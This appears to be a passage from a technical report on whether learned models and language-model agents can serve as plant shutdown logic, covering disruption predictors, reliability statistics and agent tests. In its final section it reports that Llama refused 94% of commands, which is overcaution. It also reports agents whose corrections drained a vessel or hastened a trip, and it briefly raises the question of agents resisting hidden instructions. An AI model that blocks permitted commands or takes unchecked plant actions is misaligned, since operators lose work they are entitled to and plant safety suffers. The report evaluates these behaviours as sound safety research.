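JET has the best detection figures in the table, but those figures count correct alarms rather than successful interventions. The 67 cases come from *Use of the disruption mitigation valve in closed loop for routine protection*, which covers 2011 and 2012. In those cases the valve responded to changes in two measured quantities, much as the vessel's trip responds to pressure.

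EAST is a better precedent for giving a model authority. In *Real-time prediction of high-density EAST disruptions using random forest*, Hu, Rea and colleagues (2021) first ran their model without authority, alongside normal operation. In later dedicated experiments, its alarm triggered an injection of neon, which reduced the damage. The model took about 250 microseconds to give a probability of disruption and show which measurements had contributed most. The information on measurements helped the team trace about 15% of the misclassifications to sudden changes in how well the plasma was confined. Rea (2021) reports similar closed-loop experiments on DIII-D, an American machine. *An interpretable, transferable and real time disruption predictor in HL-2A* describes a demonstration on a Chinese machine, in which a deep-learning model that was 89% accurate online triggered mitigation.

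The most recent of these results is also the weakest. In *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on eight signals from 802 discharges, 537 of which ended in disruptions. In 160 later discharges, the network caught 42 of 51 disruptions in time and raised false alarms in 18 of 109 normal discharges.

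When the same team shuffled the older discharges and tested on a random fifth at a time, the false alarm rate was 7.2%. On the later discharges it more than doubled, while the detection rate fell only slightly, from 84.1% to 82.4%. Zhou and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the test data look more like the training data, because both then come from the same operating periods. Developers who shuffle several years of plant records would also get results that make their model look better than it is. They should test on the latest period instead, preferably one that follows a maintenance shutdown or a change of feedstock.

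None of these detection rates would satisfy the vessel's target. A model that missed 2% of demands would have a failure probability of 0.02, four times the permitted 0.005, even before adding the valve's own probability of failure. The EXL-50U model missed 9 of 51 disruptions, a miss rate about 35 times the target. Fusion researchers can accept such rates because catching most disruptions is much better than catching none, and because the damage falls mainly on an experimental machine.

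The false alarm rates are even further from what a plant needs. A tokamak runs in short pulses, so researchers usually count false alarms per discharge. Suppose a JET discharge lasts 20 seconds and 2% of normal discharges cause a false alarm. That is one false alarm per 1,000 seconds of plasma, or about 31,500 in a year of continuous operation. A gas plant is much steadier than a plasma, so the real number would be far lower, but a plant owner can learn very little from a rate per discharge.

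*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) reports false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation, a measure that plants could adopt directly. The study sets the alarm threshold on one set of discharges and measures the results on another. This matters because developers can make almost any model look good by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. The study also notes that triggering mitigation needs only a short warning, while a controlled ramp-down needs a much longer one. Similarly, a warning at 46 bar on the vessel leaves enough time to close the inlet but not enough for an operator to find and clear the blockage.

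The next large machine is ITER, under construction in France. Arranz, González and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of APODIS Plasma Disruption Predictor within the ITER Real-Time Framework*, ran JET's predictor on ITER's control software in an emulated set-up. They replayed eight JET discharges 200 times, and the slowest response took 92 microseconds. The test shows that the software is fast enough, but the predictor's accuracy on ITER's plasmas remains unknown. The speed also matters little for a process vessel when there are minutes to act.

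Disruptions at ITER, like accidents at a refinery, would be too damaging for anyone to collect hundreds of examples. Vega and colleagues propose starting with models that physicists retrain between discharges. In tests on recorded JET data, such models began with one disruptive and four normal discharges and went on to detect over 99% of disruptions, with false alarms below 1%. They improved partly by learning from their own mistakes, but on the vessel the first mistake could be a missed overpressure.

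### Reinforcement learning in normal plant control

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually on a simulator first, rewarding it for good results. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let such a controller run a distillation column for 35 days. It set valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

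The controller had real authority over a chemical plant, but only over normal control, where it took over work from operators rather than from a trip. A long run without trouble is also weak evidence of how it would handle an emergency. If the vessel's outlet blocks once in ten years, a 35-day trial has about a 1% chance of including a blockage, and a year-long trial about 10%.

Safety limits are one reason reinforcement learning has spread slowly in the chemical industry. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note that the usual methods need large amounts of training data and have difficulty meeting limits that a process must never break. They propose keeping the existing operating recipe and simple controllers, and using reinforcement learning only to adjust the numbers in them. In a simulation of an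 industrial polymerisation reactor, this came close to the performance of an optimal controller. Engineers can read the resulting recipe before using it, a considerable advantage over a network that moves the valves directly.

A learned controller that cannot alter the trip can still increase the demands on it. Suppose the controller held the vessel at 43 bar instead of 40 because that was more profitable. After a blockage, the pressure would reach 47 bar in two minutes rather than three and a half, and the process safety time would fall from ten minutes to eight and a half. Small disturbances that previously peaked at 45 bar might now reach the trip limit. A plant should therefore fix the range of set points available to the model and check the demand rate after installing it.

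### No published case of a learned shutdown function in the logic

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a refinery or chemical works using a learned model as the logic of a credited shutdown function. The flame detectors come closest, since a plant may well credit a fire and gas function that relies on them, but their learned part is in the sensor rather than the logic.

The lack of published examples is limited evidence that no plant uses a learned logic solver, because plants rarely publish their trip logic and a supplier might have private installations. But a supplier with a certified learned logic solver would have strong reason to advertise it, as General Monitors did with its detector.

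Controls, Drives & Automation's *Adding AI to process safety* (2025) reports that the team behind Triconex safety controllers at Schneider Electric, a leading supplier, has a patent on using AI to analyse process hazards and check the proposed protection. The AI helps people design the safety system but does not decide when to trip. Schneider had three more patents pending on AI in the functional safety lifecycle.

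### Which features carry over to a refinery trip

| | Flame detector | Disruption predictor | Learned plant control | Classifier on the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Four infrared bands | Eight signals on EXL-50U | Measurements from one process unit | Pressure, its rate of rise, inlet flow and outlet valve position |
| Supply of test events | Testers can light fires | Hundreds of real disruptions | Plenty of normal operation, few emergencies | One blocked outlet in ten years |
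| Cost of a false action | An alarm, or a shutdown of part of the site | A lost discharge and some risk of damage | Usually lost quality or energy | About $1 million |
| Backstop | Other detectors and manual shutdown | Conventional triggers on some machines | Trips and relief valves | The 47-bar trip, if it keeps its authority, and the relief valve |

The vessel is most like the flame detector in its inputs. Both have a few measurements with a known physical link to the hazard, and a small network with fixed weights is probably enough for either. Testers can cover the combinations of so few inputs, but they could not do so for a model that reads hundreds of tags across a refinery.

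The proposed model would have fewer real events to test against than flame detectors or tokamak disruption predictors. A detector manufacturer can light heptane fires repeatedly at different distances. Tokamaks produce disruptions without anyone having to cause them, and in one type of JET experiment the disruption rate reached 80%. Engineers at the gas plant could deliberately block the outlet during commissioning, using nitrogen at low pressure, but that would test only one cause under mild conditions. Most of the remaining evidence would have to come from simulation, and a 0.005 target requires a large number of events.

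A false action has worse consequences on the vessel than on a tokamak, where the discharge would have ended within seconds or minutes anyway. The flame detector is the better comparison on this point because its buyers face the same shutdowns and restarts.

The experiments on EAST are a precedent for a model that can start a protective action. The flame detector is only a partial precedent for a model that can withhold one, because its model decides for a single sensor. If one detector rejects a real fire as a false alarm, another with a different view may still detect it. If a model wrongly vetoed the vessel's only trip, there would be no second trip to catch the error, so neither the detector's SIL 3 certificate nor its long service record is a good argument for that veto.

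The flame detector and the disruption predictors were also developed because simpler methods performed badly, whereas the vessel already has a pressure limit that works. A refinery that wants to follow these precedents should look first at hazards without a working limit, such as a leak visible on camera before gas reaches a detector.

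## Showing that a learned trip meets its reliability target

The failure rates of the vessel's transmitter and valve come from records of similar devices in service. A learned model has no such record, and its errors are systematic. But blockages differ in ways nobody can fully predict, so it still makes sense to ask what fraction of real demands the model would miss.

### Why accuracy is not a PFDavg

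Developers usually report accuracy, the share of test readings that a model classifies correctly. A model that makes one decision a minute for the vessel would make about 5.3 million in ten years, and a single blockage in that time would account for only three of them before the pressure reaches 47 bar. A model that always outputs "no demand" would therefore be more than 99.9999% accurate, but its probability of failure on demand would be 1.

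Testers therefore have to count errors per demand. One blockage is one trial, however many readings it produces, and the model passes if it closes the inlet in time. The test blockages must also occur in the same proportions as real ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write this as a weighted sum:

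probability of failure on demand = Σ error(x) × Op(x)

Here error(x) is 1 if the model gets case x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that the next demand is case x.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose that 95% of blockages happen in normal running, where the model misses 0.1% of them, and 5% happen during start-up, where it misses 10%. Its probability of failure is

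0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006

A test set with no start-ups would give 0.001, which appears to meet the target comfortably. A set made up of half start-ups would give 0.05. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 recommends including extra cases of rare, high-impact events. This is a good way to find errors, but the tester has to restore the real proportions before quoting a PFDavg.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, says that accuracy targets for models are typically 80% to 99%, far short of what SILs require. The comparison is loose because railway SILs limit dangerous failures per hour, whereas the vessel's target is per demand.

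### How many demands without a failure

Suppose a model misses a fraction p of demands, and that its result on one demand doesn't affect the next. The chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true fraction is below p, the run must be long enough that a model as bad as p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

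| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free demands needed | Years on one vessel, at one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.005 | 598 | 5,980 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 |

Demonstrating the vessel's target in service would therefore take about 6,000 plant-years. This figure counts every blockage, including those the operator clears, because the model monitors the pressure from the beginning.

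A model with a true miss rate of one in 1,000 demands is five times better than the target, but it has only a 55% chance of passing this test by getting through 598 demands without a miss. If the tester allows one miss, the required number rises to about 950. If the developers retrain the model on the case it missed, they have to start counting again, because the retrained model is a different model and may have new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about repairs to ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long period of operation without a failure.

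### Charging the model's errors to the loop

The target of 0.005 applies to the whole loop, so only part of it can be allotted to the model. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes treating a learned model as a statistical model and counting its error rate toward the limit on random dangerous failures. In the paper's example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most 10% of demands, with 5 percentage points allotted to the hardware and 5 to the AI.

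Suppose that a model misses 1% of demands and is the sole decider on the vessel. The hardware still contributes 0.0049, so the loop comes to

0.0049 + 0.01 = 0.0149

This is three times the target, and the loop falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The expected frequency of leaks rises to about once in 6,700 years, while the tolerable frequency is once in 20,000 years. Better hardware cannot bring the loop to its target, because even with devices that never failed it would still be at 0.01.

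The existing hardware leaves less than 0.0001 for the model's miss rate. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 36,500 failure-free demands. A second shutdown valve in series would reduce the hardware's share to 0.0016 and leave 0.0034 for the model, which could be demonstrated with 880 failure-free demands. If a plant is determined to use a learned model, adding the valve would probably cost less than gathering the extra evidence.

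Braband and Schäbe also count statistical uncertainty toward the AI's error allowance of 0.05. In their example, a classifier sorts objects into two groups by a single normally distributed measurement. The designer must estimate each group's mean and spread from samples, and therefore calculates the error rate α from pessimistic values of both. A small probability γ remains that a true value lies outside its confidence limit. Braband and Schäbe therefore count α + 2γ, and use the whole allowance by setting α to 0.025 and γ to 0.0125.

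This makes the usual 95% confidence look weak, because counting all of the remaining 5% doubt as failure probability would exceed the vessel's target tenfold. With two valves, a designer might divide the available 0.0034 into 0.0024 for the miss rate and 0.001 for a single doubt term. The model would then need about 2,900 failure-free demands instead of 880. This is very cautious because it assumes the model misses every demand if its true miss rate exceeds the confidence limit.

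Khlaaf (2023) objects to this whole approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help to find the design faults behind them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, offers a partial answer. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. A miss rate per demand is therefore meaningful as long as the mix of demands stays the same.

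Braband and Schäbe's sum is a good reason to reject a model that exceeds the budget, but a weak reason to accept one that doesn't, because Khlaaf is right that the rate doesn't explain the misses. If a model misses 0.3% of demands because it fails on every blockage during a cold start, engineers should fix that fault even if the loop's total is acceptable.

### What the classic limits rule out

The best-known arguments against proving software reliability by testing date from 1993. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes longer to achieve and to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that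 this kind of testing can support only fairly modest reliability claims.

Butler and Finelli consider systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

The vessel's target is much less strict. Butler and Finelli also identify an exception that fits a shutdown function quite well: testing takes less time if a system rarely receives inputs and engineers can test each one quickly. With 0.1 seconds per test, their million-year example falls to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. They call this optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer. Neither is a serious obstacle on the vessel. A simulated blockage takes at most ten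 minutes at real speed, so 598 of them take at most about 100 hours, and the tester only has to check whether the inlet closed in time.

For the vessel, the harder condition to meet is Littlewood and Strigini's requirement that test cases statistically represent operational use. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and running more simulations doesn't solve that problem.

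### What prior confidence can add

An assessor may have evidence besides test results, such as how carefully the developers worked or how a similar model performed elsewhere. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible miss rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor specify the prior distribution only partially. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of a few ranges. Many prior distributions fit those statements, and the paper derives the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction after the observed tests.

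Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the vessel's model misses no more than one demand in 1,000, but has no opinion about how often it misses demands in the remaining 10% of cases. Before any tests, the worst case is a 10% chance that the model misses every demand, so the predicted probability of missing the next one is about 0.1. Under Salako and Muhammad's formula, ten failure-free demands reduce this probability to 0.0047, and 100 reduce it to 0.0014.

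The Bayesian calculation needs ten demands instead of 598 mostly because of the assessor's 90% belief. If the assessor were 90% sure only that the miss rate was at most 0.005, no number of successful tests would bring the worst-case prediction below 0.005. The rest of the difference arises because the ten demands support a prediction for the next demand, whereas the 598 support a 95% upper limit on the miss rate.

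So the assessor has to justify the belief. For conventional software, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes to test a theory that work done to a standard gives some confidence that the program has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this carries over to neural networks, because testers find failures in them too easily. Their doubt is well founded for large image classifiers, but less clearly so for a network with four inputs and a known mass balance, in which an assessor could reasonably have more confidence. However, nobody has a track record of such models in trips from which to derive the 90% figure.

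The formula also assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly. Hundreds of runs on one simulator share its errors, so an assessor should be wary of counting them as independent trials.

### Simulated demands

A simulator can produce 598 blockages in a few days, with different gas compositions, flows and closure speeds. If the model trips in time on all of them, the tester has shown with 95% confidence that it misses less than 0.5% of the blockages that the simulator generates. Applying this result to the plant requires evidence that the simulated blockages are representative of those in the plant.

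TR 5469 lists four things to check about the simulator: whether it suits the purpose, whether its tests can reveal the relevant faults, whether its code is correct and whether its results match reality. For the vessel, engineers could compare the simulated pressure curve with measurements from the low-pressure nitrogen test during commissioning. They would still have to argue that the agreement holds at 47 bar with real gas.

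Cases missing from the simulator are a greater problem than small inaccuracies in it. Suppose a hydrate plug also blocks the transmitter's sensing line in 1% of real blockages. If the simulator can't reproduce this and the model misses every such case, the model's failure probability is at least 0.01, however many simulated runs it passes. Even if it handled every other demand correctly, it could meet the 0.005 target only if such cases made up no more than 0.5% of demands.

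In *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) used simulated failures to study the production of ethylene oxide, a flammable gas made from ethylene and oxygen. The reaction gives off heat and can run away if cooling fails. The researchers found no detailed plant recordings of past accidents, so they modelled the process in AVEVA Process Simulation, a widely used commercial simulator.

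They ran each failure 125 times, choosing the size of the disturbance at random from a fixed range and adding a little noise to the other measurements. The main tests used six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, including a leak before the compressor and a cooling-water valve stuck closed. The program DisPLAS then learned short if-then rules for recognising each failure, normally from readings taken six seconds after the failure began.

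The study measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | Learned rules | Best conventional method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six failures, usual plant sensors | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ten failures, usual plant sensors | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
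| Six failures, every monitored variable | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Waiting longer raised the rules' average AUC from 0.81 at two seconds to 0.98 at twenty. With more data, the average fell from 0.94 at 25 runs per failure to 0.87 at 125. Amblard and colleagues also list what appear to be the same default settings twice, with averages of 0.92 and 0.93 and lowest scores of 0.82 and 0.86. The three-point lead over conventional methods is therefore encouraging but not decisive.

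These results are useful for choosing sensors, comparing methods and estimating how soon a failure becomes recognisable, but they can't support a PFDavg. AUC does not fix a trip threshold, so it gives no miss rate. The researchers chose the random ranges, which do not reflect how often each disturbance occurs in a plant. Even detecting one failure in all 125 of its runs would only show a miss rate below about 2.4%. The study also assumes that two failures never happen together, which excludes cases such as a blocked outlet with a faulty transmitter. Amblard and colleagues propose the rules as advice for operators and don't suggest connecting them to a trip.

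### Pooled plant data

Testing on real demands avoids the simulator's gaps, and many plants together have more demands than one plant does. A hundred vessels like the example would produce 598 blockages in about 60 years, and a thousand would produce them in about six years. Developers can also replay recordings of past demands through the model instead of waiting for new ones.

This works only if the vessels are similar enough to count as one population. Braband and Schäbe require every copy of a system to be similar and to work in a similar environment. A company with dry gas at 900 sites and wet gas at 100 has plenty of evidence about dry gas, but the total of a thousand is misleading for a vessel that handles wet gas. Archives can also be biased, because a plant is more likely to have kept clean data from a trip that worked than from an accident that damaged the instruments.

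Braband and Schäbe put the threshold for a proven-in-use claim at three million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and note that such totals are hard to reach. For a shutdown function, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of demands in those hours. Three million hours on vessels like this one would include about 34 blockages, just enough to rule out a failure probability of 0.1. The same hours on vessels that never blocked would provide no evidence that the model trips when it should.

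### Formal verification of a small network

Formal verification can cover every input within a stated range, whereas testing covers only a sample. An engineer writes the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints, adds the opposite of the desired property, and gives both to a solver. Any solution the solver finds is an input on which the network violates the property. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds throughout the range.

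For the vessel, the property might be that the network signals a demand whenever the pressure is between 46 and 60 bar and rising by at least 1 bar a minute, for any inlet flow and outlet valve position within their normal limits. According to Bensalem and colleagues, methods that calculate approximate bounds can handle networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. Modern image and language models are too large for these methods, but a four-input classifier is easily small enough.

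The proof covers the network but not the instruments. If the sensing line is blocked and the transmitter reads 41 bar while the vessel is at 48, the inputs fall outside the stated property and the proof doesn't apply. Engineers also have to check that the solver treats rounding the same way the controller does, and that the decision comes early enough for the valve to close.

A more basic difficulty is that the property engineers prove can defeat the purpose of a veto. If they prove that the network always agrees to a trip when the measured pressure is above 47 bar, the network can never block a false trip caused by a transmitter that reads high. A useful veto needs a narrower property, such as always agreeing when the measured pressure is above 47 bar and more gas is entering than leaving. The safety of the trip then also depends on the flow meters.

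Some methods prove only local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe networks built to limit how quickly the output can change, which makes such guarantees easier to obtain. A guarantee that covers input errors of up to 0.3 bar would be valuable if the transmitter is accurate to 0.2 bar. But a network can be robust and still give the wrong answer about a blockage.

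### Replacing the network with rules

Developers can also use machine learning to discover a rule and then leave the model out of the trip. TR 5469 mentions this option, in which a person extracts knowledge from the model and writes it as traditional software. The rule might be "close the inlet if pressure exceeds 44 bar, is rising by more than 1 bar a minute, and outflow is below half of inflow". Programmers can review and test the code by the usual methods.

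The ethylene study shows why inspecting learned rules matters. One rule, learned from readings taken after twenty seconds, diagnoses the stuck cooling-water valve when a temperature is between 165 and 166 °C. The rule may separate the simulated failures well, but a process engineer would see at once that a trip condition should still apply at 167 °C. The engineer could easily miss the same flaw in a neural network.

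Readable rules may be less accurate. When Amblard and colleagues limited the decision trees in one conventional method to four levels instead of fifteen, the method's average AUC fell by about 0.1. Explaining a complex model afterwards is not a good substitute for readable rules. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that SHAP, a common explanation method, can misrepresent a model whose inputs are correlated, as the vessel's pressure and rate of pressure rise are. They think the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation for now is to use a model that is interpretable by design.

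If engineers rewrite the model as rules, they no longer have to certify a network. The rules may still miss a kind of blockage that was absent from the data, but engineers can at least compare them with the hazard study line by line. For a vessel with four measurements and well-understood physics, this looks like the most practical way to use machine learning in a credited trip.

### A structured safety case

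None of these methods is sufficient alone, so a developer will probably have to combine them in a safety case, a documented argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that AI cannot be shown to follow conventional good practice and that alternative safety arguments are therefore needed. It organises the argument under ten headings, including verification, data, security, human factors and maintenance.

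For the vessel, the top claim might be that the model misses at most 0.34% of demands when the vessel holds dry gas between 20 and 60 bar. Formal verification could support this claim where readings are accurate, and simulation could support it for blockages that develop at different speeds. Replayed plant data could help show that the simulator is realistic. TR 5469 adds four checks on the test data: every hazard in the study has matching cases, the cases cover each hazard's reasonable variations, there are enough cases, and the model's outputs are stable across similar cases.

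The structure helps an assessor find the weakest step, which will usually be the one from simulated blockages to real ones, but it does not strengthen that step. Braband and Schäbe similarly complain that a draft of UL 4600, an American safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles, covers what developers should argue but not how. Even if a safety case has ten complete chapters, the vessel's PFDavg remains unknown without a defensible miss rate.

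### When the demands change

Every statistical result above assumes that future demands will resemble the tested ones. Data drift breaks that assumption.

Take the model that misses 0.1% of blockages in normal running and 10% during start-up. If the plant begins to start and stop more often, and the start-up share of blockages rises from 5% to 20%, its failure probability rises from 0.006 to

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.021

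If the testers recorded results separately for each kind of demand, they can recalculate the figure quickly. Otherwise, they have only the overall average and must repeat the tests.

The plant needs new test cases, not just a recalculation, when the blockages themselves look different. For example, wetter gas can form hydrate plugs that close the outlet slowly and in stages, and the old miss rate for normal running then no longer applies. A safety case should state the gas compositions, operating modes and instruments for which its figure holds, so that a change to any of them triggers a review. Monitoring in service can detect changes in everyday readings, but if a blockage occurs only once every ten years, a change in the blockages may stay hidden for decades.

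## Assessing a language-model agent for shutdown decisions

Formal verification and counts of failure-free demands suit a small frozen classifier with four inputs, but not a language-model agent, because nobody can list all its possible inputs. An assessor can still start with five simpler checks: whether the agent receives the plant state, answers in time, gives the same answer to the same input, resists instructions hidden in the text it reads, and remains on the same version. Failing any of these checks rules out giving the agent authority over a trip.

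### Plant state in the agent's input

Whether "reopen the inlet" is a safe command depends on whether the vessel's outlet is still blocked. In November 2026, Taukoor and colleagues at Singapore Management University published a test built from commands like this. It has 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair gives a model the same command in two machine states, one where the rules allow it and one where they forbid it. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is allowed when the tank is 50% full and forbidden at 96%.

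A short proof shows that the text of the command cannot settle such a pair. A model that sees only the text receives identical input both times. If it always answers the same way, it is wrong in one of the two states. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability q, it is right in the safe state with probability q and in the unsafe state with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is

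q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever the value of q. The chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is never more than a quarter. A more capable model can't do any better, and neither could a person.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They gave each model the command alone, then added the safety rules, then the state values. They asked every question five times and scored the most common answer. A pair counted only if both answers were right.

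| | Pairs correct, text only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Program that applies the rules | – | – | 15 |

The three successes without state were luck, since the models had given different majority answers to identical prompts. When the prompts included state, three of the models improved, but Llama still refused 94% of the commands. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 of the 15 pairs, so it was responding to the values. This doesn't show whether it was reasoning about them or matching patterns.

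Accuracy alone can hide a model's inability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Without state information, Mistral Small refused everything and scored 66%, while the smaller Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. Neither model could distinguish the cases, although the scores make Mistral Small look far safer. Commercial-style content filters were also unreliable. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands that depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

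The rule program's perfect score is unsurprising because the same rules had set the correct answers, but it does confirm that the rules and state values were enough to decide every case. It also leaves proponents of an agent with the question of why a plant would need one if engineers can write the rules down and run them directly.

The scores are weak evidence of how reliable language models are in general. Only the filling station's rules came from a real controller; the other rules and all the commands were written for the study. Even a perfect score on all 15 pairs would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that a model fails on fewer than 18% of such pairs. All four models are small. The state values were complete, current and clearly labelled, whereas a plant may supply a reading that is a minute old, and the vessel's pressure changes by 2 bar in that time. The proof does not depend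 on these test conditions and applies to any model, so an assessor should trace each measurement that the decision depends on and confirm that it reaches the agent.

### Larger models on simulated plants

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) tested much stronger models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5. It received a prepared summary of the plant, including the margin to each limit and the time left before reaching it. It couldn't move valves directly, but it could change set points within fixed ranges, switch on ready-made control functions, run prewritten procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown.

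There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. The plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs under basic control alone, and in none with Sonnet-5 or with the plant's own engineered advanced control. A simple table of alarm responses also kept the plant running, but Sonnet-5 was better at diagnosis. It named the true cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in two. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the table was not designed to diagnose anything and a run counted as correct if any of the model's successive answers was right. The model's final answers were less accurate.

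The scoring is a bigger problem for assessing a shutdown function. The test counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, and the engineered controls could recover the plant from every dangerous scenario, so shutting down was never the right decision. An agent with a strong bias against tripping the plant would therefore have scored very well.

Some agents also created demands on the shutdown system. Across four model configurations, the agents intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no action. Nearly all of these interventions were harmless, but in one run the model GLM-5.2 mistook a passing disturbance for a compound fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant tripped. An automatic check had approved each action separately but could not detect that the sequence was leading to a trip.

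In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) found similar behaviour with four smaller models on a simulated reactor and distillation column. The simulation has 11 safety functions that the agents cannot bypass. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant, compared with five to eight when GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reacted to alarms and new faults. But when a drum was leaking, one agent lowered the drum's level set point, which drew out more liquid and brought the trip forward from about 46 minutes to 23.

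In four of the 20 scenarios, the condenser lost cooling and no single action available to the agents could keep the plant within its limits. These cases matter most for assessing shutdown decisions, because the right response may well be to shut the plant down. Neither study measured how reliably an agent recognises when shutdown is the right response.

### Response time

Both studies made the agent's task easier than it would be on a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent decided. Alhazmi applied each action after an assumed three-minute delay, however long the model took to respond.

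The table shows how such delays would affect the vessel if an agent started work at the 44-bar alarm and nothing else acted. The first five times are averages that Vyas and Mercangöz measured.

| Agent and the check on its proposals | Time per decision | Vessel pressure when the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no check | 8 s | 44.3 bar |
| GPT-5 nano, rule-based check | 28 s | 44.9 bar |
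| Mistral 7B, no check | 76 s | 46.5 bar |
| GPT-5 nano, check by simulation | 118 s | 47.9 bar |
| Mistral 7B, check by simulation | 405 s | 57.5 bar |
| Sonnet-5, delay assumed by Alhazmi | 180 s | 50.0 bar |

The conventional trip acts at 47 bar, so the last three answers would come too late. In the second-slowest case, the relief valve would already be opening. The Mistral times come from one local graphics processor, and faster hardware would shorten them. Checking an agent's proposals by simulation makes them safer but takes much of the available time, especially when the agent has to revise a rejected one.

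The pause could also make an agent too slow for the fastest fault in the published *OperAItor* scenarios, a reflux pump failure that stops the plant after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm that kind of fault. An agent that then needed 405 seconds would answer almost two minutes after the plant had stopped.

Some real trips leave far less time. On the British refinery steam system where engineers proposed a delayed trip, a total loss of cooling spray brings the pipe to its design temperature in 5 minutes 6 seconds. According to PTQ, the steam reaches the trip limit after 3 minutes 47 seconds, which leaves 79 seconds. The trip's own sensor, logic and valve need an estimated 15 to 60 seconds, so an agent that began deciding at the trip limit would have between 19 and 64 seconds. A conventional logic solver typically takes no more than about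 1.5 seconds.

Response times also get worse with age, for example as valves foul. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* advises designers to allow for this, so that the function is still fast enough at the end of its service life. An agent hosted by a cloud provider could also slow down whenever the provider's servers are busy, regardless of the agent's age.

An assessor needs the distribution of the agent's response times, not just the average. A correct trip signal that arrives too late is a missed trip, so if 1% of the agent's answers were late, it would fail to meet the vessel's target of 0.005 even if all its decisions were correct. The supplier should provide this distribution, measured during an alarm flood, when the agent has the most to read.

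### Repeatability

The five repeated calls in the Singapore study give a rough idea of how consistent small models are. With rules and state, Mistral 7B gave the same answer all five times in 49 of 50 cases, and Mistral Small did so in 45. A trip requires consistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and Mistral Small was far more accurate than Mistral 7B despite being less consistent.

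Missing information made the answers less stable. When Qwen had the rules but not the state, its five replies agreed in only 19 of the 50 cases, compared with 49 when it had both. An assessor who sees an agent change its answer between identical calls should check the agent's inputs for missing information before blaming the model's randomness.

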